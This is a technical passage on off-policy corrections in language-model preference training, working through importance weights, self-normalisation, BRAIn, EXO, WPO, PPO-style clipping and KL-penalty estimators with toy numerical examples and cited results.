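Most responses from the reference model are ones that the target $\pi^*$ rarely produces, and this gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. The policy in training is usually closer to the target, so a developer may prefer to sample from it. The weights then have to change. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the responses, multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

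$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The first factor corrects for sampling from $\mu$ instead of the reference model, and equals 1 when the two are the same. The second factor is the weight for reference samples. The table gives an example in which the sampling policy has moved part of the way to the target.

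| Response | $\mu$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ | $\exp(r)/Z$ | Weight | $\mu$ × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.213 | 0.425 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.572 | 1.048 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4.272 | 1.709 | 0.427 |

The last column is $\pi^*$, as it should be. The code has to store $\log\mu(y\mid x)$ when it generates each response, because the policy will have changed by the time of the update. Decoding settings also affect $\mu$. At a temperature of 0.7, a model samples from a sharper distribution than its raw log-probabilities describe. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, so some responses can never be sampled, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

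### Leaving out the ratio

It is easy to reuse code written for reference samples on samples from the policy and mistakenly keep the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$. Training then fits $\mu\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised. For the $\mu$ in the table, D would get a probability of 0.619 instead of 0.427.

The error compounds over rounds. Suppose the first round uses reference samples and reaches $\pi^*$ exactly. The second round samples from $\pi^*$ and multiplies by $e^r$ again:

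| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| Multiplied by $e^r$ | 0.085 | 0.471 | 2.322 | 8.580 |
| After round two | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 |

The last row is the target for $\beta=0.5$. In general, $n$ rounds at $\beta$ give the target for $\beta/n$, and a third round here would raise D to 0.903. With the correct weight, the second round changes nothing, because D's factor of 4.272 is multiplied by a ratio of $0.1/0.427=0.234$, which gives 1. The product is also 1 for the other three responses.

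If the code draws fresh samples at every update, the mistake removes the KL penalty altogether. The average update is then

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]$$

which maximises the expected exponentiated reward. The best policy for that always answers D, whatever the value of $\beta$.

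Replacing the reference model between rounds has the same compounding effect, and some developers do it on purpose. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ran PPO in stages and measured each stage's KL penalty from the previous stage's policy, which they acknowledge weakens the penalty. In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the penalty with everything else unchanged raised the win rate over reference summaries from 59.6% to 67.5%, as judged by a larger reward model. A weaker penalty can therefore improve results, but developers should choose it deliberately.

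### Self-normalised weights

The exact weight still contains $Z$. The usual way to avoid it is to draw $K$ responses to the same prompt and divide each unnormalised weight by the group's total:

$$a_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big),\qquad \hat a_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j}$$

The factor $1/Z$ is the same in every exact weight, so it cancels in $\hat a_i$. Any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards also cancels.

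The price is bias. D's share of a group can never exceed 1 however many Ds turn up, and it is zero when none do, so lucky groups don't fully make up for unlucky ones. For any quantity $f(y)$ whose average under the target is $\bar f$, the error in the expected estimate is roughly

$$-\frac1K\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[w(x,y)\,\big(f(y)-\bar f\big)\big]$$

With reference samples at $\beta=1$, the estimate of D's probability is too low by about $0.78/K$ for groups of $K$ samples. This gives the 0.05 found earlier for groups of 16, and 0.012 for groups of 64. With the closer sampling policy from the table, the shortfall is about $0.21/K$.

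Random error shrinks more slowly than the bias, as $1/\sqrt K$, so it matters more in a single large group. Training averages over many groups, so using more prompts or steps reduces the random error but not the bias, which depends on the number of responses in each group.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste samples. If one response in a group of 16 has nearly all the weight, the group is worth little more than one sample. The effective sample size measures this:

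$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is $K$ when all weights are equal and nearly 1 when a single weight dominates. As the group size $K$ grows, ESS divided by $K$ approaches $1/\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$, which we can compute exactly for the toy prompt.

| Samples from | $\beta$ | $\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$ | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 2.44 | 41% |
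| Reference model | 0.5 | 5.82 | 17% |
| $\mu=(0.2,\,0.25,\,0.3,\,0.25)$ | 1 | 1.22 | 82% |

Sixteen reference samples at $\beta=1$ are therefore equivalent to between six and seven draws from the target, and sixteen from $\mu$, which is closer to the target, are equivalent to thirteen.

The ESS computed from a sample doesn't account for responses that never appeared, so although a low value is a reliable warning, a high value is only weak evidence that the sample is adequate. For example, a group of six As, five Bs, three Cs and two Ds has an ESS of 6.6. A group of seven As, five Bs, four Cs and no Ds has a higher ESS, 9.6, even though it misses the response that makes up 43% of the target.

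For long texts the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ becomes the main problem, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the tokens were independent, the effective shares would multiply too. Suppose each token's ratio is typically within about 10% of 1, which gives a share of 99% per token. A 100-token response then has a share of $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, a 500-token response has 0.7%, and a 1,000-token response has 0.004%. In principle, the reward factor offsets the ratio as the policy approaches the target, where every exact weight is 1. But a real policy also drifts in ways unrelated to reward, such as preferring one synonym over another, and this drift accumulates in the ratio. Reference samples avoid this problem because their weights don't include the ratio.

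### BRAIn

Pandey and colleagues blame noisy gradients for the limited success of distributional policy gradients and similar methods on preference data. Their algorithm, BRAIn, combines the self-normalised weights above with a baseline, so poor responses can have negative weight. It starts with both the sampling policy and the trained policy equal to the reference model, then repeats three steps.

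1. Pick some prompts, generate $K$ responses to each from $\mu$, and store each response's reward, its log-probabilities under $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its weight $\hat a_i$.
2. Run a few hundred gradient updates on all the data collected so far.
3. Copy the trained policy into $\mu$.

Because each response keeps the log-probability from the model that wrote it, old responses remain usable with the right weight.

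The baseline comes from a standard identity. Probabilities always add to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero. BRAIn estimates that average from the same $K$ responses and subtracts it:

$$b_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)},\qquad \hat b_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j},\qquad \text{update}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_i-\hat b_i\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

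In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, sampled from the reference model at the start of training, the target's shares are 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, and the policy's are all 0.25. Each weight is the target's share minus the policy's, which gives −0.218, −0.163, −0.013 and 0.394.

This fixes the small-sample failures of purely positive weights. In a group of four copies of A, every weight is zero, whereas weighted maximum likelihood would raise A's probability. In a group without D, the update compares A, B and C with each other and leaves D's parameter unchanged, provided the four unnormalised log-probabilities are free parameters. When the policy matches the target, $\hat a_i$ equals $\hat b_i$ in every group, so every update is zero, whereas DPO's updates cancel only on average.

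#### What the estimator minimises

Two self-normalised estimates go into the update, so one might expect it to aim at the wrong policy. Pandey and colleagues prove that it doesn't. The update follows the gradient of a KL divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$D_K=\mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_K\sim\mu}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat a_i\log\frac{\hat a_i}{\hat b_i}\right]$$

The proof is short. Only $\hat b_i$ depends on $\theta$, and $\mu$ is fixed, so

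$$\nabla_\theta\log\hat b_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\sum_j\hat b_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j)$$

Averaging this over $i$ with weights $\hat a_i$, which add to one, gives the update. (One line of the paper's appendix has a stray factor of $\beta_{y_i}$ in the gradient of the logarithm.)

$D_K$ is zero when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$, and positive otherwise. If the two differ, the target $\pi^*$ assigns a higher probability than the policy does to some response $y$, and a lower probability to another, $y'$. In a group with one copy of $y$ and $K-1$ copies of $y'$, the target's share for $y$ exceeds the policy's, so that group contributes a positive divergence. The argument requires that $\mu$ can produce every response that the policy can, and under that condition the optimum is exact even for $K=2$. Self-normalisation biases the estimate of the forward KL's gradient, but the resulting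 objective has the same optimum.

When the samples come from the reference model, $\mu$ drops out, $b_i$ becomes $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $D_K$ is InfoNCA's loss with its inner multiplier set to 1, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy. If $K=2$ as well, and the higher-scoring response gets a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, the loss becomes DPO's with a multiplier of 1. Pandey and colleagues use "DPO-sft" for this case, meaning DPO on reference samples with labels from a reward model. As with InfoNCA, always labelling the higher-scoring response the winner removes the KL penalty, so $\pi^*$ is no longer the target of this version of DPO. Soft labels, such as 0.953 for D against A, keep $\pi^*$ as the target.

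#### Results

Pandey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with 32 responses per prompt. They also started from DPO and made one change at a time until they reached the full method. The table gives win rates over the dataset's preferred answers, first according to the reward model used in training and then according to Mixtral, a separate language model.

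| Version | Training reward model | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on reference samples | 87.4 | 66.7 |
| Soft labels | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| All 32 responses compared at once | 93.3 | 73.9 |
| Sampling policy updated (BRAIn) | 95.4 | 74.4 |

Updating the sampling policy, the part of BRAIn that needs the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, contributed least. Under the independent judge, it added half a point, which is within the margin of error of about 1.2. Soft labels and large groups account for nearly all of the improvement.

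Removing the baseline lowered the win rate under the training reward model from 95.4% to 58.3%, and a baseline without self-normalisation recovered only 0.8 points. Performance levelled off at about eight responses per prompt.

On Reddit summaries, with Mixtral as the judge, BRAIn's output beat the reference summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% to 60.6% for the other methods. When GPT-4 compared BRAIn directly with ordinary DPO on 500 posts, BRAIn won 42.1% of the comparisons and DPO won 38.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On dialogue, BRAIn won by a wide margin, 44.0% to 21.4%.

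Pandey and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over tokens rather than summing them, which affects how to read all of these figures. Averaging makes the ratios less extreme, but if it applies to both sets of shares, it also changes the target. For responses of equal length $T$, the two sets then agree when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Tr/\beta)$. The effective penalty is therefore $\beta/T$, so a nominal $\beta$ of 1 acts like 0.01 on responses of 100 tokens.

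### EXO and the direction of the divergence

The same two sets of shares also give a reverse KL. Ji and colleagues use it in a method called efficient exact optimisation (EXO), with samples from the reference model. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_K\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat b_i\log\frac{\hat b_i}{\hat a_i}\right]$$

The general form splits the penalty into two factors, $\beta=\beta_\pi\beta_r$, where $\beta_\pi$ multiplies the policy's log-ratio and $1/\beta_r$ multiplies the reward. For the group of A, B, C and D at the start of training, EXO's weights are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. They rise in equal steps, as the rewards do, while BRAIn's weights rise exponentially, so D receives almost all of the positive weight.

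As $K$ grows, EXO's gradient approaches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, so in the limit it matches the gradient of KL-regularised reward maximisation for any network. The "exact" in the method's name refers to this property. EXO does not need samples from the policy during training, but the reference samples must include good responses, and $K$ was at most 8 in the comparison of sample sizes.

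Ji and colleagues also say that DPO minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, and therefore spreads probability too widely when the network can't represent the target. Their theorem concerns a generalised DPO loss with $K$ responses and soft labels from a reward model. That loss is again $D_K$, and in the limit of large $K$ its gradient is that of the forward KL.

Ordinary DPO has $K=2$. For one pair, its loss is a forward KL between two Bernoulli distributions over which response is preferred, the annotators' and the policy's. The toy example shows how much this can differ from a forward KL between distributions over responses. Each row gives the average update to the four unnormalised log-probabilities when the policy equals the reference model and the pairs are sampled from the reference model and labelled according to Bradley–Terry.

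| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.315 | −0.127 | 0.114 | 0.327 |
| DPO on pairs | −0.153 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Reverse KL | −0.400 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Multiplying DPO's row by 2.6 gives −0.40, 0.01, 0.21 and 0.18, which is almost exactly the reverse KL's direction. This is because a label's distance from one half, $\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12$, grows roughly in proportion to the reward gap when the gap is small, whereas the forward KL weights responses by $e^r$. DPO's direction can differ from the reverse KL's later in training, and if the network can't represent the target, the pairwise loss has a different minimiser from either KL. But the claim that "DPO is forward KL" applies to large groups and is a poor guide to how DPO behaves on pairs.

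EXO has a version for human labels too, and there exactness fails. A reverse KL is infinite if the label gives the loser a probability of zero, so Ji and colleagues smooth the labels to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response. Minimising the average loss on that pair gives

$$\beta_\pi h_\theta=(2p-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where $h_\theta$ is DPO's log-ratio gap. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, reward gaps of 1 and 3 become 2.12 and 4.16. The fitted gap grows with $2p-1$, as in the squared loss of IPO, and the smoothing constant sets its scale. Only the version with a reward model aims at $\pi^*$.

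The experiments, from 2024, used models of up to 6 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each method's output over the dataset's preferred response, for Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, human labels | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO, human labels | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO, soft labels from a reward model | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 52.0 |
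| EXO, reward model | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | 60.0 | 63.0 |

The two reward-model versions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the direction of the KL, and reverse KL did better by 23 and 11 points. In a separate test on film reviews, the forward version got worse when $K$ rose from 4 to 8, which fits Ji and colleagues' account. BRAIn is evidence against that account, since it also uses forward KL but improved with larger groups. The main comparison also used the same hyperparameters for EXO and DPO, which may not suit both directions equally well.

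### Weighting preference pairs

Importance weights can also go on DPO's pairs, with a different purpose. Here they shift the average from $\mu$ to the current policy, so that training on old pairs imitates training on fresh ones. If both responses in a pair come from $\mu$, the correct weight is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\mu(y^+\mid x)\,\mu(y^-\mid x)}$$

The probability that annotators prefer $y^+$ is the same whichever model wrote the responses, so it cancels in the importance weights. Under ideal conditions, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the source of the pairs, so the weights don't change it. They matter when the model can't fit every pair, because they make it more accurate on the kind of response the policy now writes.

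#### Weighted preference optimisation

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies DPO's loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The paper justifies the weight by imagining that pairs are sampled from the policy and kept only if the dataset labels them. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+)\pi_\theta(y^-)$.

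Ackermann and colleagues object that the weight is not divided by $\mu$, so it is correct only if the data came from a uniform policy. The toy example supports this. At the start of training on reference samples, the data are already on-policy, so every pair should have the same weight. Weighting by $\pi_\theta$ instead gives extra weight to responses that are already common in the data, and D's share of the responses falls from 10% to 3.3%.

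The method that Zhou and colleagues recommend has less of this problem. The raw product of token probabilities is unusable anyway, because a 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.7 has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. They instead divide each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$, the expected probability of a token sampled at that point, and take the geometric mean over tokens. This gives the policy's own responses similar weights. The weight still doesn't depend on which model wrote an off-policy response, but for many public datasets nobody outside the companies concerned can compute that model's probabilities.

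When the training data were UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, weighting raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Changing the data had a larger effect. Unweighted DPO reached 37.9% and 44.2% when trained on a mixture of the starting model's responses and GPT-4's, with new labels from GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues say that weighting doesn't close the gap to real on-policy data.

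The most useful finding may be that weighting by the dispreferred response alone did about as well as weighting by both. Weighting by the preferred response alone was worse than plain DPO in most settings. This makes sense if the policy learns little from avoiding answers it would never give, but can learn from a good answer even if it wouldn't have written it.

Later tests are less favourable to WPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' results, it is ahead of DPO in three of six comparisons and behind in three, although they describe a consistent improvement. In the speech experiments of Vu and colleagues, WPO was as sensitive to $\beta$ as DPO. Its word error rate rose from 4.8% to 25.6% when $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and like DPO it made the expert recordings less probable.

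#### Ratios to the reference model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the full ratio, with the reference model as $\mu$. Their reason concerns the KL penalty. For small gaps, DPO's loss is approximately

$$\log2-\tfrac12\beta h_\theta+\tfrac18\beta^2h_\theta^2$$

If the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the term acts as a KL penalty. With pairs from the reference model, the squared term restrains only the responses that the reference model tends to write, and probability can drift to unlabelled responses. Applying importance weights to these pairs restores the KL penalty on average.

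They cap the weight to control the noise, though the printed formula has "max" where it should have "min". A cap of $e$, about 2.7, worked best. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and $\beta=0.01$, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the summarisation data and then declined, while the weighted version kept its performance. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted version scored 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for a method with an added chi-squared penalty. The model tested there was trained on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses, so the ratio was incorrect.

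Training is probably stable mainly because the weights shrink, rather than because they are capped. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell throughout training, as the policy moved away from the responses in the dataset. Pairs with tiny weights hardly affect the policy, so learning slows down by itself, which they compare to early stopping. This slowdown is useful, but a run in which most weights are close to zero no longer imitates on-policy training well.

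Ackermann and colleagues put the correct pair weight on the reward model's loss instead. After each stage of PPO, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to generate. On summarisation with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three stages raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

The weights may explain little of this gain. To limit the variance, the method caps the ratio at 10 and raises it to the power 0.001, so no pair can have a weight above 1.003. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable still has a weight of about 0.9. In the single-seed ablation, resetting the KL penalty alone reached 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% with two-stage training and 71.7% with three-stage training.

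## Policy gradients and regression on the policy's own samples

Forward-KL training needs importance weights because it averages over the target $\pi^*$, which nobody can sample from. Reverse KL averages over the policy, so the policy's own samples will do. Let $b_\theta$ be the quantity that the KL-regularised objective averages:

$$b_\theta(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b_\theta(y)\big]$$

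The parameters affect $J$ both through the sampling distribution and through $b_\theta$ itself, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[b_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second average is zero because probabilities always add to one. For the same reason, subtracting a constant baseline from $b_\theta$ leaves the average gradient unchanged. To estimate the first average, the developer samples responses from the policy, computes $b_\theta$ for each, and multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by that value, treating it as a constant.

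At the start of training on the toy prompt, $b_\theta$ equals the reward. With the average of 1.0 as the baseline, the weights for A to D are −1, 0, 1 and 2. At $\pi^*$, $b_\theta$ equals $\beta\log Z=1.548$ for all four responses. For example, it is $0+1.548$ for A and $3-1.452$ for D. A group-average baseline therefore makes every weight zero, whichever responses the policy produces.

The gradient's size is at most the standard deviation of $b_\theta$ times the typical size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a similar bound based on the variance of $b_\theta$. The gradient can therefore be tiny before training has reached the target. For example, training stalls at the reference model if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently generates.

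### Noise near the target

Under plain maximum likelihood, by contrast, each sample moves the policy even at the optimum. Suppose we could sample from $\pi^*$ and the policy already equalled it. A sample of D would still raise D's unnormalised log-probability by 0.573 times the learning rate, and any other sample would lower it by 0.427 times the learning rate. These changes average to zero.

Huang and colleagues prove this contrast for distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. When the two models agree, the sampled reverse-KL gradient is zero for every batch, while the variance of the gradient from fine-tuning on the teacher's responses shrinks only as the batch grows. This noise comes from the plain likelihood estimator, not from the forward KL itself. BRAIn also minimises a forward KL, but its centred weights are zero when the policy matches the target.

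The advantage can reverse when the student's and teacher's distributions differ greatly. If the student often generates responses that have almost zero probability under the teacher, the log-ratio weights become large. Huang and colleagues show that the variance then grows as the square of the log-ratio, while the variance of the likelihood gradient stays bounded.

Their experiments fit this account, though each used a single random seed. When the teachers were the student's own 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained for 50 to 200 steps, reverse KL scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than fine-tuning on teacher responses, averaged over three mathematics tests. With a much stronger teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning raised the student's score from 15.3 to 47.5, while reverse KL lowered it to 3.2. These results don't transfer directly to learning from rewards, where forward-KL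 training has no teacher to sample from and must use noisy exponential weights.

### How sampling noise reduces variety

Noise that averages to zero can still have a lasting effect if each round samples from the result of the last. Suppose a policy gives C and D a probability of 0.5 each, and a noisy update changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, with either equally likely to gain. The expected probabilities are still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever one gains.

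Huang and colleagues study the effect in iterative self-distillation, where a model repeatedly trains on its own samples with no reward. The expected change in the parameters is zero at each step. They prove that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. With two responses and one free logit, this condition holds only while the more likely response has a probability below about 82%.

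In experiments, entropy still drifted down over long runs, even when training lowered every sample's probability instead of raising it. In that case, most steps raised entropy because likely responses were sampled and penalised most often, but occasional large drops outweighed the gains.

In reinforcement learning experiments, Huang and colleagues found that methods which subtract a baseline to reduce gradient noise lost less entropy than training without one, at a similar final training reward. An ideal baseline reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, so this result is fairly direct evidence that gradient noise contributes to entropy loss.

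Falling entropy does not always mean less variety among good answers, however. With a reward of 1 or 0, a success rate $\rho$, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the policy restricted to right and wrong answers, the entropy divides into three parts:

$$H(\pi)=H_{\text{coin}}(\rho)+\rho\,H(\pi^+)+(1-\rho)\,H(\pi^-)$$

$H_{\text{coin}}(\rho)$, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho$, is at most 0.693. In the experiments, wrong answers had several times the entropy of right ones, so total entropy would fall as accuracy rose even if the mix of right answers never changed.

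The conditional KL penalty of Huang and colleagues discourages changes in that mix. To estimate its gradient, they take the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each correct response in a group and subtract the average over the correct ones. Suppose C and D are correct, and training has raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.5 and left D at 0.1. In a group with one C and one D, the centred values are 0.458 and −0.458, so the penalty lowers C's reward and raises D's by the same amount. If both probabilities had doubled, the penalty would be zero. It is also zero for wrong responses and for groups with fewer than two correct responses.

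Huang and colleagues also tested the trained models on other mathematics problems. Those trained without a penalty did well on tests resembling the training data but collapsed on the hardest set of competition problems. Models trained with the conditional penalty generalised better than those trained with an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

### Samples that are a few updates old

Generating text is slow, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and a ratio corrects the average:

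$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,b_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This ratio turns an average over the old policy into one over the current policy. Unlike a target weight, it contains no reward, and it equals 1 until the first update. If the toy policy has moved from the reference probabilities to 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25, the ratios for old samples of A to D are 0.5, 0.83, 1.5 and 2.5.

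PPO limits these ratios by clipping. With $\rho$ now denoting the ratio and $A$ the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good response stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a bad one once its ratio falls below 0.8. In the example above, A and D would both have stopped contributing. If each batch could raise D's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.1 to the target's 0.427 would take about eight batches.

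PPO's baseline comes from a value network, a second large model that predicts the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces this prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt and keeps PPO's clipping.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, object that clipping does not keep the new policy close to the old one or adapt to the response. A clipped sample is wasted because it has no gradient, and updates from other samples can still change its probability. The same fixed range applies to every response, whereas a KL penalty allows a large ratio for one response if the total divergence stays small.

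#### Per-token and whole-response ratios

Common implementations of PPO and GRPO compute the ratio for each token. A token's ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the preceding text. If every token in a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, each ratio is 1.01 and nothing is clipped, although the whole response is now 145 times as probable. Per-token clipping therefore only weakly limits how much the distribution over responses can change.

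The exact whole-response ratio is usually too noisy. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), introduced in 2025, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the example the ratio is again 1.01, so it is not an exact correction, but GSPO uses it to clip or keep each response as a whole. Because averaging hides large changes, GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range than GRPO.

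*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Math model. GSPO averaged 49.3 over five mathematics tests, and GRPO averaged 46.7. Nearly half of the difference comes from five extra problems that GSPO solved on one small test.

#### Mismatched software and asynchronous training

Samples can be off-policy even before the first update. Many systems generate text with software built for fast inference and compute gradients with different software. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights because they differ in numerical precision and the order of operations. If the log-probability of each token differs by a consistent 0.002, the probability of a 1,000-token response differs by a factor of 7.4.

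Training software often recomputes $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of using the log-probabilities recorded by the sampler. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides any mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the recomputed ones. Storing the sampler's own log-probabilities reveals the mismatch, and a capped ratio can then correct for most of it.

Asynchronous systems keep generating samples while the policy trains. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles with samples that lagged well behind the policy. A KL penalty stabilised some runs that were unstable without one, but only when it was computed in certain ways.

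### Estimating the KL penalty

An exact KL divergence over texts is out of reach, so training code estimates it from samples. Three estimators are common. With $u=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a response sampled from the policy, they are

$$k_1=u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12u^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-u}-1+u$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the correct KL, and $k_3$ usually has less noise. $k_2$ is biased but accurate when the two models are close. A good estimate of the divergence need not have a good gradient, though. For any estimator $k$,

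$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k]+\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

Adding $k$ to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second, because $k$ is then treated as a constant.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator does in the loss. The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero, so it adds noise and no penalty. The gradient of $k_2$ is $u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For $k_3$, the average is

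$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\left[-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]=-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the forward KL to the reference model (Tang and Munos call it the reverse KL). The table checks these results at $\pi^*$, where the update from a correct penalty should exactly cancel the update from the reward. The entries are average updates to the four unnormalised log-probabilities at $\beta=1$.

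| Response | Reward | $k_1$ in loss | $k_2$ in loss | $k_3$ in loss | Reward and $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.177 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.315 | 0.138 |
| B | −0.188 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.127 | −0.061 |
| C | −0.026 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.114 | −0.141 |
| D | 0.391 | 0 | −0.391 | −0.327 | 0.064 |

With $k_1$, nothing opposes the reward, and training moves towards a policy that always answers D. With $k_3$, the policy moves away from $\pi^*$ and settles at $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, the target under a forward-KL penalty, which gives A probability 0.126 and D probability 0.566. GRPO popularised this use of $k_3$, so a developer who uses GRPO's usual loss is not training towards the exponential tilt.

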